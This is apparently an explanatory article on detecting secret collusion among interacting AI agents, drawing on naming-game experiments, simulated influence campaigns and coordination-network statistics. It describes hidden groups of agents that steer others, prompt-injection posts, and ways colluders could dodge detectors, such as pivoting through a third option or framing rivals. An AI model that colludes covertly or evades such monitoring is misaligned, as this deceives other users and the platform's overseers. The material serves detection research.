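# Detecting coordinated inauthentic behavior among interacting AI agents

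## Coordinated inauthentic behavior when the accounts are AI agents

Coordinated inauthentic behavior is activity by online accounts that work together while hiding either their coordination or who is behind them. Platforms and researchers developed the idea for social media, where the hidden party may be a political campaign, a state agency or a seller of fake popularity. Today an account may also belong to an AI agent, which is a language model that acts repeatedly under one account or role, with memory or tools, and interacts with others. The person or organization that runs one or more agents is their operator. Agents that read each other's posts, vote on each other's proposals or trade with each other can also steer each other, which means acting to move other agents' choices, beliefs or conventions toward a chosen target. If a group of agents does this in secret, an observer has to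 find the group from the traces it leaves, much as with a covert campaign among people.

### Coordination and concealment

The term comes from Facebook's enforcement policy. On 31 July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it did not want networks of accounts misleading people about their identity or purpose. More than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Facebook could not say who ran them, and Alex Stamos, then its chief security officer, wrote in the same announcement that it did not need to know this to enforce its policy. One clue in the company's records was that, for seven minutes, the administrators of a Page called "Resisters" had included an account that Facebook had already tied to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian group behind much of the abuse around the 2016 US election.

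The policy targets conduct rather than content. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) explained that most of what such campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic accounts. The offense is deceiving people about who is speaking or how many people really agree.

Coordination and concealment can each occur without the other. In June 2020, teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, report that Facebook's head of security would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. A person posting alone under a false name conceals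 their identity without coordinating with anyone. Coordination and concealment together are not always harmful. Mannocci and colleagues give the example of participants in the Arab Spring, who organized online and hid their names from their governments.

Platforms have struggled to define the boundary between acceptable and inauthentic coordination. Twitter's rules, as quoted in *Trend Alert* (2021), allowed users to coordinate in support of a cause but forbade them to coordinate "artificial engagement or amplification". The campaigns in that paper, from an Indian general election, were hard to classify under these rules. An organizer directed people to push chosen messages into Twitter's trends, yet at least the occasional participants supported the cause. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated operations that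 rest on false identities and use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version also listed deception about the popularity of content and about who owns or controls an account. Those two criteria apply to AI agents better than "false identity" does, because an agent's persona is invented anyway.

Astroturfing, in which an organizer fakes grassroots support for a cause, product or person, is the best-known use of the tactic. Researchers were looking for it on Twitter well before Facebook coined the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior". *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) contrasts the task with spam filtering, which often checks a message for a known link or set of tags. An astroturfed message can look ordinary on its own, so the paper's system examined how messages were spreading.

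### From single accounts to groups

The first detectors of automated accounts examined each account separately. Researchers trained a classifier on accounts labeled "bot" or "human", then used it to label new ones. The widely used Botometer drew on more than 1,200 features of an account, including its profile, connections, language and the timing of its actions. This approach works as long as each bot differs visibly from a person, but bot makers soon made bots that resembled people. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) cites experiments in which users recognized 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones.

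Language models have since removed more of the evidence. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recounts Ferrara's 2023 argument that awkward syntax and repetitive wording came from the cheap templates and small models operators had, rather than from automation itself. He argued that these flaws disappear once an operator can afford a good model.

Comparing accounts avoids some of this trouble, because an operator who wants an effect needs many accounts pushing the same way. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes 23 Twitter accounts that took the same handle (public name) within five days in March 2017. Changing a handle is not odd in itself, so inspecting any single profile would not have revealed the pattern. Analysts generally start by collecting behavioral traces, which are recorded actions that can be compared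 across accounts, such as posts, votes, links, replies or timestamps. They then build a coordination network, a graph whose nodes are accounts and whose edges are weighted by how similar the accounts' traces are.

Cresci counted more than 230 papers and found that new detectors that analyze groups first outnumbered those that analyze individuals in 2018. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) still includes account-level detection, alongside content-level and campaign-level detection, and assigns coordinated inauthentic behavior to the campaign level.

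Group detection brought its own errors, which Cresci listed as unsolved. A small, loosely coordinated group of bots may leave too little evidence to find, while a crowd of highly organized people may look automated. Coordination is also a poor guide to automation, since Pacheco and colleagues found likely bots and likely humans working together in the same malicious campaigns. Benign groups coordinate too. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found coordinated activity in all four of its comparison communities and warned that a forced yes-or-no verdict would flag legitimate accounts.

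### What changes when every account is an agent

On a platform for AI agents, automation is not evidence of deceit. An automated account that poses as a person on a network meant for people misleads its readers, so analysts who have found a suspicious group often compute bot scores for its members. Mannocci and colleagues describe this as a common way to estimate inauthenticity. On a platform for agents, every account would deserve a high score, so the score could not distinguish deceptive accounts from honest ones. A human could still deceive others by posing as an agent, and an agent can misrepresent who runs it and whether it acts alone.

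The more serious difficulty is that similarity is weaker evidence of inauthentic coordination when the accounts are AI agents. Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users are somewhat independent of each other, and treat a "surprising lack of independence" as the sign of coordination. Cresci also distrusts large clusters of similar accounts, because human behavior varies more than automated behavior does. Neither premise is safe to apply to AI agents. Two agents built on the same model may answer the same post in much the same words, and two agents with the same operator may share instructions and a schedule, without either pair hiding anything.

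A detector therefore needs a null model, a description of how similar the agents would look if none of them colluded. For AI agents, this baseline has to account for shared models and shared operators. There is little to borrow from research on human platforms, which Mannocci and colleagues say still lacks well-defined null models.

*Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes a shift from campaigns that persuade people to campaigns in which agents steer other agents. Some of the methods are familiar, such as manufactured agreement, but others exploit how language models process text. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes a post so that a model treats it as an instruction, such as to vote for something or follow an account. An agent with access to its owner's email or files may then act on the instruction outside the platform.

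An honest agent that picks up a colluding group's message and repeats it will produce traces much like the group's own, so a detector that uses only posts and timestamps cannot easily tell them apart. Facebook faced a similar problem with human users in 2018, when the administrators of five legitimate Pages unwittingly co-hosted a protest event with "Resisters", an inauthentic Page, and helped to publicize it. The company disabled the event but contacted those administrators to explain, since they had been recruited in good faith.

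### Four ways to act alike

Suppose that forty agents on a forum recommend the same software library within an hour. Quite different histories could lie behind that record:

1. One operator openly runs many agents. The company that makes the library runs all forty, and every profile names the company.
2. Agents coordinate openly on a task. Forty agents with different operators agree in a public thread to test the library, divide up the tests and post their verdicts when the last test finishes.
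3. Agents converge without any agreement. Forty unconnected agents run on the same model, meet the same question and give the answer that the model tends to give.
4. Agents collude in secret. The company runs the forty agents under unrelated names, and each poses as an independent user of the library.

Only secret collusion is coordinated inauthentic behavior, and only it should trigger an alarm. Colluding agents steer toward a shared target and hide that they are acting together. Honest agents take no part in hidden coordination, even if they look similar. Similar or joint behavior with an innocent cause is benign coordination. An open campaign by forty company agents may be a nuisance, but readers can see where it comes from and discount it.

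Mannocci and colleagues make similar distinctions about coordination among people. They separate central control, such as a network of bots with one master, from self-organization, such as retail investors on Reddit coordinating against short-sellers of GameStop shares in January 2021. They distinguish both from the spontaneous convergence behind some viral trends. Identifying one of these patterns doesn't establish whether anyone is hiding anything. In the forum example, the text and timing of the forty posts could be identical in all four histories. The histories differ in what caused the similarity and in what the accounts disclosed about it.

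Secret collusion takes more than one form. The forty agents might know about each other and plan together over a private channel, or the company might give each agent the same instruction separately, so that no agent knows it belongs to a group. Both forms deceive readers equally, but they leave evidence in different places. A private plan may show up in messages between agents or in a model's internal computation, whereas separate instructions may show up only in the company's records.

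### Where agents meet

The largest public example of an agent population is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum exclusively for AI agents that launched in late January 2026. According to *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), humans cannot post directly. They run an assistant, such as one built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, that posts, comments and votes through the site's programming interface. Discussions are grouped by topic into communities called submolts. The paper's archive covers nine days, up to 5 February, and includes 27,269 agents, 3,790 submolts, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

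Registrations far exceeded that. Tran reports over 1.5 million accounts roughly two weeks after the launch, and that data exposed by a security flaw, which Moltbook has since patched, tied about 1.5 million agent accounts to only 17,000 humans, or about 88 per person. The second finding matters more for detection. Identity checks were weak, so an account could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script or a person. Moltbook is useful as a test bed because thousands of agents with many different owners left a public record there, but outsiders cannot say with confidence which of those agents were independent.

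Agents also meet in smaller, more formal settings, such as committees and debates. In a committee, several agents judge the same question and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers. In a debate, agents state positions over several rounds and may revise them after reading the others. The traces are votes, arguments and changes of position, and there may be very few of them. Four colluding members of a committee of seven can decide every majority vote. A committed minority, a small group that keeps to one choice whatever the others do, may need fewer than four members if it can persuade the rest. But four matching votes on one question are weak evidence of collusion, since four competent judges would often agree. Cresci's warning about small groups fully applies here.

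In markets, agents quote prices, place bids and trade. Colluding sellers could keep prices high while each claims to have set its own price independently. Independent sellers with the same costs may also arrive at the same price, so the baseline problem applies here too, and matching prices alone don't establish collusion.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents, of which 20 collude and 980 are honest. A detector flags 65 agents, including 16 colluders and 49 honest agents.

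Recall is the share of colluding agents that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest agents that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged agents that collude, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The detector catches most colluders and clears 95% of honest agents, but about three of every four agents it flags are honest because honest agents far outnumber colluders. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of colluders in the population. If 200 of the 1,000 agents colluded, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, and precision would rise to 80%.

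Most detectors output a score and flag whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Pacheco and colleagues accepted lower recall to limit false alarms, keeping only the strongest similarities between accounts.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two colluders score 0.9 and 0.6 and three honest agents score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the colluder scores higher in five of the six possible colluder-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC doesn't account for how rare colluders are, so most of the agents that a high-AUROC detector flags can still be honest.

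Detection scores also depend on whether a study counts agents, groups or coordination episodes. An episode is an interval in which at least *k* distinct agents act on the same target within a set time window. If all 20 colluders form a single group, a detector that identifies the group from five of its members may score 100% recall on groups but 25% on agents.

All of these figures depend on knowing who colluded. On social media, the labels often come from campaigns that a platform has already caught. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* acknowledges that many more were probably still running on Twitter, so recall in such a study covers only the campaigns already found. Experimenters who plant colluding agents in a simulated population know every one of them, but they test only against the kinds of collusion they thought to plant. The choice of test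 data can also make a detector look better than it is. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* attributes inflated benchmark results to random sampling, and recommends training on older data and testing on newer data, or training on one platform and testing on another.

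## How a hidden group of agents steers the others

The clearest evidence on how a few agents can steer many comes from the naming game, used to study how a group without a leader settles on a shared word. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of language-model agents play the game, then added agents that kept to one different word whatever the others did.

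### How a convention forms

The standard population has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step the simulation picks two of them at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees the list in a new random order every time, so no letter can win because of its position.

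An agent's prompt contains the rules and a record of its choice, its partner's choice and its points in each of its last five interactions. This record is empty at the start. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a population, so an agent has no reason to consider what the whole group does.

The first pairings mostly fail because agents have ten letters to choose from. Agents then learn from their partners. In a two-letter version of the game, agents running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded (99.4% of the time) and switched after a failure (97.3%). A letter that gets slightly ahead therefore produces more matches, is stored in more agents' memories and gets chosen more often. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by round 15, while Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, took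 longer. The team's later papers count a round as one pairing per agent. Populations of 200 agents also converged.

All of these agents were honest, and nobody had planned their agreement.

### A bias that no single agent has

The ten letters would work equally well as conventions, but some win more often than others. Sometimes this is because individual agents already prefer a letter. When agents running Llama-3-70B-Instruct with empty memories can choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly pick A, and their populations settle on A.

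When the only choices were Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference between them with an empty memory. Yet for each of two models, all 40 populations ended on M, and most runs with the other two models also ended on M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias to how agents respond to mixed histories. When an agent running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it next picks M with probability 0.848. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the swapped history, first playing Q against M and then M against Q, would pick Q with the same probability, but it does so with probability 0.451. The lean toward M is small at first (by the third interaction agents choose M about 56% of the time), and repeated matching amplifies it. The team calls M the strong convention and Q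 the weak one.

Interaction can also reverse a preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested eleven word pairs on four models. Individual Llama agents favored "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay". Above a certain population size, every population that reached consensus settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

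Someone investigating a suspected campaign might test the agents one at a time, find them neutral, and conclude that somebody must have pushed the population toward M. That conclusion would be wrong here, because nobody pushed it.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in these experiments may have read about naming games in training and may be reproducing the published result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the findings by pointing to the collective bias and the tipping points. Biased consensus also appeared in the original experiments when random six-character strings replaced the letters.

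In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that agents agree quickly because they share a prior preference over the names. In those experiments, every agent normally saw the names in the same order. When each agent got its own order, seven of eight models still converged in every run, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. Which explanation is right matters little for detection, because the null model has to include the agreement either way.

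### How large the group must be

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting with a population whose agents remembered only successful interactions on one letter. They then added a committed minority that always played the other letter. When the minority was below a critical size, the population settled into a mixture of the two letters. At the critical size, the rest of the population switched to the minority's letter.

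| Model | Runs ending on M / Q, no minority | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 40 / 0 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 40 / 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 26 / 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 36 / 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

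The zero means that a Llama-3.1 population placed on Q drifts to M by itself. Sixteen of 24 agents is a majority, so the term "committed minority" does not fit that case. A controlled experiment with human groups found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for models come from only ten runs per condition (three for Llama-3-70B-Instruct), and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models.

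Bin Tareaf ran a similar test on newer and mostly smaller open-weight models, with ten names and minorities of 10% to 40%. A minority of 20% was enough to sway two of the nine models, 30% swayed two more, and 40% swayed another three. No minority tested swayed the other two.

Even for one model, there is probably no single threshold for the share of agents needed to change a group's convention. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used words for emotions, colors and shapes, as well as letters, as convention labels. For one pair of emotion words in a DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could move the group from one word to the other, but the reverse change required more than 63%.

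The group's position in the network also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few agents have many connections and most have few. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random ones and 35% when they held the least-connected. A small group in good positions is harder to find by counting members. But under the paper's main interaction rule, an agent's number of interactions is proportional to its number of connections. The best-connected agents averaged about 55 connections and the least-connected about 4, so each of the best-connected agents would leave over 12 times as many choices on record.

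In all these experiments, the committed agents never argue and do not need to know about each other, which makes them a fair model of a group whose operator gave each member the same instruction separately. Other simulations vary how much teammates know about one another.

### Steering by argument

A colluding group on a forum would try to persuade the other agents. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated discussions among 200 agents whose starting opinions came from the histories of real Reddit users. The researchers added 80 agents that argued for the opposite of the initial majority view and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

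The effect varied widely by topic. Opposition to capitalism rose from 2% of the 200 agents to 35%, opposition to abortion from 7.5% to 20%, and opposition to feminism from zero to 0.5%. The paper attributes these differences to the strength of the initial consensus, which it describes as weak for capitalism. That explanation fits the numbers badly, because without the added agents capitalism had the largest majority of the four topics, at 89%.

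The number of agents and their reach both mattered. On abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and an effect first appeared at 40. But in a separate run with a population of 50, a single agent whose posts reached everyone raised opposition from about 10% to 43%. A group's size is therefore a poor guide to its influence without a measure of who sees its posts.

All of this depends on comparing the discussion with one that had no added agents. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds that comparison into a much larger simulation of influence campaigns. In each active run, a hidden manager guides 1,000 campaign accounts among 10,000 simulated civilians. A matched baseline run has the same civilians, platform and rules, but no campaign accounts or manager.

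The measured outcome is a belief on a scale from 0 to 10, such as trust in public institutions. A post can move it only through a chain of recorded steps. The post must first become visible to a civilian, who must then encounter it. A language model next rates its relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and a fixed formula turns those ratings, together with the civilian's trust in the source, into a change of belief. The campaign's effect, which the paper calls directional lift, is

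lift = q × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

where each term is the civilians' average belief and q is +1 or −1, depending on whether the campaign wants to raise the belief or lower it. If trust fell by 0.5 with the campaign and by 0.2 without it, a campaign against trust would have a lift of 0.3.

Across 13 matched pairs of runs, the average lift was 0.132 for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for reduced trust in public institutions. These are small shifts on a ten-point scale from a campaign with one account for every ten civilians. Their size also depends on the researchers' choice of formula, and Olejnik and colleagues say that they do not estimate real-world persuasion. The design can still be used elsewhere, because the baseline subtracts whatever the population would have done anyway, including the collective biases of the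 naming game.

A real platform cannot be rerun without the hidden group, so an analyst who sees opinion shift cannot tell how much of the shift would have happened anyway. The analyst has to look for evidence in what individual agents did.

### Choices that ignore history

The main observable sign of steering in the naming game is that committed agents, unlike honest ones, choose names regardless of what has happened to them.

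Suppose that in a settled population an honest agent departs from the convention 3% of the time, while an agent committed to another letter departs every time. A committed agent is then 1/0.03, or about 33, times as likely to depart as an honest one, which is the likelihood ratio for commitment after one departure. If departures are independent, two in a row give a ratio of 1/0.03², or about 1,100.

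Honest agents may far outnumber committed ones, though. With 980 honest agents and 20 committed ones, as in the earlier detector example, about 29 honest agents would depart on a single occasion, along with all 20 committed ones. Requiring two departures in a row would leave about one honest agent and all 20 committed ones. So repeated observation helps a great deal, provided that the 3% departure rate for honest agents is right.

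It usually isn't right for every agent at every moment. The choice probabilities that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show how far it can be off:

| What the agent remembers | Probability that it plays Q next | Likelihood ratio if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes with M | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| A success with M, then M against a partner's Q | 0.841 | 1.2 |
| Q against a partner's M, and nothing else | 0.049 | 20 |

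In the first case, a switch to Q is strong evidence of commitment. In the second, it is almost no evidence, because an honest agent that has just met somebody playing Q usually switches to Q. An analyst who applied the flat 3% would count that switch as evidence by a factor of 33 instead of 1.2, and would accuse the agents that the group had just won over. In the third case, the agent tried Q, failed, and tried Q again, which is a more reliable sign of commitment because honest agents in this model rarely do that.

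The test therefore needs a list of how an honest agent would act after each possible history. Such a list is feasible in the naming game because, with two words and five remembered interactions that each record two choices, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* describes how to extract the model's choice probabilities for every memory state. Simulations that used these stored probabilities closely matched simulations that queried the model directly.

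Nobody can list all the possible histories of a forum agent, because it has read long threads, may have used tools, and follows its owner's instructions. A platform that logs what each agent reads could instead feed one agent's history to fresh copies of the same model and see how often they make the same choice. This would require knowing the model, the instructions and what the agent had read, and an outsider on Moltbook generally knows none of these.

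### Agreement among dissenters

Even a perfect test for commitment can't distinguish a member of a colluding group from an agent holding out alone. The lone agent may be following its owner's instructions, have a fault that stops it from using its memory, or have information the others lack. Evidence of collusion comes from several agents departing toward the same target.

This evidence is stronger when there are more alternatives to the convention. If ten alternatives are equally likely and five agents depart independently, the first can choose any of them and each of the other four matches it with probability 1/10. All five therefore agree with probability (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With only one alternative, as in the Q-and-M experiments, all dissenters agree automatically, so their agreement is not evidence of coordination. The same is true of a yes-or-no vote in a committee.

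The 1 in 10,000 figure is also valid only if the analyst picked the five agents before looking at their choices. If 1,000 honest agents each depart 3% of the time, about 30 do so on any one occasion, or three per alternative on average. The chance that five or more of them choose the same alternative is above 80%. Twenty colluders on a single alternative would still stand out clearly against an expected three.

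A shared model weakens the evidence further. If agents departing from the convention choose one particular letter 60% of the time because the model favors it, five independent dissenters will agree with a probability of about 0.6⁵, or 1 in 13. On average, 18 of the 30 honest dissenters would choose that letter, almost as many as there are agents in the whole colluding group. With a preference as strong as the one for A in the full alphabet, agreement would be almost certain.

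Steering that needs the fewest agents may also leave the least evidence. A group that promotes an option the model already favors needs fewer members, as the thresholds for the weak convention show, and honest agents that depart from the convention will tend to choose the same option. In the Llama-3-70B-Instruct population, one agent in 48 was enough to overturn the weak convention, and a single agent can't form a pattern with others. A group pushing an option that honest agents on that model almost never choose needs more members and is easier to detect.

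### The evidence does not last

Once the convention has changed, honest agents play the new letter because it fills their memories, and committed agents play it because they always have. Their choices are the same, so the likelihood ratio for any new choice is close to 1. An analyst who starts after the change needs records from before it. A group that is too small to win is easier to detect, because the population stays mixed and the group's members keep dissenting. A detector tested mainly on failed campaigns could therefore seem more effective than it would be against successful ones.

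The group can also leave early and still change the outcome. In *Indirect tipping*, the population often had enough momentum to finish the change after the committed agents were withdrawn. He and colleagues removed their 80 agents at round 30 of 50. Every agent that argued for the group's position after that was honest, but opposition to abortion still ended 5.5 percentage points higher than in the discussion without the group.

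Colluding agents can be less rigid than the ones in these experiments. They can follow the existing convention some of the time, or divide the steering among many agents so that none departs from the convention often. They can also change their target. Flint and colleagues describe a Qwen population in which moving the group directly from one convention to another took 17% of the agents. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third option and then switching to its real target. Chances to do this were rare, and switching too late left the population stuck on the third option. A test that looks for agents that stick to one choice would do worse against this group, but a test could look for the switch itself, because all the members change their choice at the same moment, whatever each has just experienced.

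## From recorded actions to suspected groups

An outside analyst rarely knows what an agent had read or remembered when it acted, so the analyst usually cannot apply the test for committed agents. But the analyst often has a log of who did what, which is enough to build a coordination network.

Pacheco and colleagues describe four steps for building a network of accounts and searching it for suspected groups. They choose behavioral traces, link each account to the features in its traces, convert those links into similarities between accounts, and find clusters in the resulting network. The method requires no labeled examples of past campaigns and works with any action that a platform records.

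### Choosing what to compare

An analyst chooses which trace to compare by first guessing what the group is doing. For example, an analyst who suspects that accounts are promoting a website would compare the links they share. The best traces are those that independent accounts seldom have in common.

Pacheco and colleagues studied tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections and linked accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They reasoned that an operator could have a language model reword each message, but the reworded messages would probably keep the campaign's hashtags. They found 617 daily instances of coordination, involving 1,809 accounts. In the largest group on one of those days, 404 accounts had tweeted through Backfire Trump, an app that posted on its users' behalf after gun deaths. The shared app explains why their hashtags matched, and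 agents built on the same software framework could match for the same reason.

Most traces from social media have a counterpart among agents. These counterparts include tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run an outside program, such as a web search, and shared memories, which are stores of notes that several agents can read and write.

| Trace on social media | Counterpart among agents | Innocent reason for a match |
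|---|---|---|
| Retweets and likes | Upvotes, votes on proposals | The same model judges the same posts |
| Shared links | Tool calls that open the same page, citations of the same entry in a shared memory | A search tool ranks that page or entry first |
| Hashtag sequences | Sequences of tool calls | The framework has a default workflow |
| Mentions and replies | Messages to the same agents | The agents have the same task |
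| Repeated text or images | Wording of messages and arguments | The agents run on the same model |
| Posting times | Times of votes, messages and tool calls | The agents run on the same schedule |
| Names and creation dates | Agent names and registration times | One operator openly registers many agents |

Outsiders can see only some of these actions. A forum may publish vote totals without showing who voted, and tool calls usually appear only in the operator's logs.

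Analysts also exclude accounts with too little activity, because two matching votes don't establish a pattern. Pacheco and colleagues required at least five tweets with images, eight tweets or ten retweets, depending on the type of behavior they were comparing. In a committee that votes only a few times, a similar minimum could exclude every member.

### A worked example with six agents

Suppose that six agents on a forum have upvoted these posts:

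- A: 1, 2, 3, 4
- B: 1, 2, 3, 5
- C: 2, 3, 4, 5
- D: 1, 6, 7
- E: 1, 7, 8
- F: 1, 6, 8

The second step turns this log into a bipartite graph, which has two types of node (here agents and posts) and edges only between nodes of different types. Agent A has edges to posts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third step projects the graph onto the agents by removing the posts, connecting the agents directly, and weighting each pair by how similar their votes are.

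A simple weight is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two accounts share divided by the number that at least one of them has:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B both upvoted posts 1, 2 and 3, and together they upvoted five different posts, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The other two pairs among A, B and C also score 0.6. D and E share two posts out of four and score 0.5, as do the other pairs among D, E and F. A pair with one agent from each trio scores at most 1/6, because the two agents share at most post 1.

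The fourth step is to find clusters. A common approach is to delete every edge below a threshold and treat each set of agents that are still connected, directly or through others, as a suspected group. A threshold of 0.55 flags A, B and C, while a threshold of 0.45 flags both trios.

These numbers don't show which trio is dishonest, if either is. D, E and F might be secretly promoting posts 6, 7 and 8 for a seller while A, B and C are unconnected agents interested in the same topic. The log would look the same if the roles were reversed.

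### Giving rare items more weight

Jaccard similarity weights every shared item equally, although five of the six agents upvoted post 1 and only two upvoted post 4. If two agents act independently and each upvotes a post with probability 0.5, both will upvote it a quarter of the time, but if the probability is 0.01, both will upvote it only once in 10,000 times. A shared rare item is therefore better evidence of a connection than a shared popular one.

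The usual correction is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, a weighting borrowed from text search. It gives account *a* the following weight on item *i*:

w(a, i) = tf(a, i) × ln(N / nᵢ)

Here tf(a, i) is the number of times that the account acted on the item, N is the number of accounts, and nᵢ is the number of accounts that acted on the item. Each account becomes a list of weights, and cosine similarity compares two such lists:

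cos(a, b) = Σᵢ w(a, i) w(b, i) / [√(Σᵢ w(a, i)²) × √(Σᵢ w(b, i)²)]

When the weights are nonnegative, the result ranges from 0, if the accounts share nothing with a positive weight, to 1, if their weights are proportional.

In the example, post 1 gets a weight of ln(6/5), or 0.18. Posts 2 and 3, with three upvotes each, get 0.69, and the other posts, with two each, get 1.10. The next table compares the results with Jaccard similarity and with a cosine that weights all posts equally.

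| Pair | Jaccard | Cosine, equal weights | Cosine, TF-IDF weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| A–C, B–C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| D–E, D–F, E–F | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Most similar pair across the trios | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The link between the trios almost disappears because it consisted only of the popular post. The pairs within the first trio are also no longer equally similar. A and B lose much of their similarity because one of their three shared posts is post 1, while C shares a rare post with each of them.

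This can change who gets flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, A and B are still connected through C, so an analyst who looks for connected agents flags both trios, while one who requires a direct link between every pair in a group flags only D, E and F. Under Jaccard similarity, no threshold flags D, E and F without also flagging A, B and C.

TF-IDF gives no weight to a post that every agent has upvoted, so a group that succeeds in steering everyone to its post removes that post from the comparison. If C also upvoted post 1, for example, all six agents would have done so, and the post's weight would be ln(6/6), which is zero. This is another reason to keep records from before a campaign succeeds.

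### Deciding which links to keep

In a large population, most pairs of accounts that share anything share very little, so analysts have to decide which links deserve attention. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of links when comparing images and the strongest 0.5% when comparing retweets or posting times. A percentage cutoff limits the number of accusations, but it keeps some links even in a population with no colluders. A fixed threshold such as 0.55 can exclude every link, but Mannocci and colleagues point out that analysts usually choose it arbitrarily and that a value suited to one dataset or trace may not suit another.

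Some analysts instead keep links that are statistically significant, whatever their absolute weight. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) recommend filters of this kind. One of those they cite, which Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani published in 2009, compares each link with the same account's other links. If an account divided its total weight at random among *k* links, the chance that a given link would receive at least a share *p* is

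(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For an account with five links, one of which holds 60% of the weight, the chance is 0.4⁴, or about 0.03, so the link passes a 5% test. None of the Jaccard links among the six agents passes, since the lowest chance is about 0.18, for A's and B's links within their trio. A few agents with a few votes provide too little data for this test.

Nizzoli and colleagues also give each account a degree of coordination instead of a single yes-or-no verdict. They raise the threshold in small steps and search for communities again at each step, starting from those found at the previous one. In the six-agent example with Jaccard weights, D, E and F stay together up to a threshold of 0.5, and A, B and C up to 0.6. They applied this method to 11.3 million tweets from 1.2 million users. Graded scores preserve information that a fixed threshold discards, but they do not measure concealment.

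Another approach removes accounts with low eigenvector centrality rather than removing links. An account's centrality is high when it has strong links to other accounts that are themselves central, so members of a dense cluster score higher than two accounts that match by accident. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), this pruning raised precision by an average of 0.42 over filtering links, with similar recall, on campaigns that Twitter had identified. The analyst still has to choose a cutoff. *Unveiling Behavioral Differences in Bilingual Information Operations* (2025) used 0.01 and, having no labels to check it against, compared how well separated the resulting clusters were.

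A dense cluster can also contain an innocent account. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021) warn that someone can make an account look coordinated by building a network around it. Colluding agents could easily do this to a rival by copying its votes.

### Combining traces and adding time

A group may upvote different posts but cite the same memory entries, so an analyst who compares only votes would miss it. The analyst can instead build a network for each type of trace, such as votes or memory citations, and fuse them by linking two accounts if any of the networks links them. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* proposed a fused network because it found that different traces exposed different members of a campaign.

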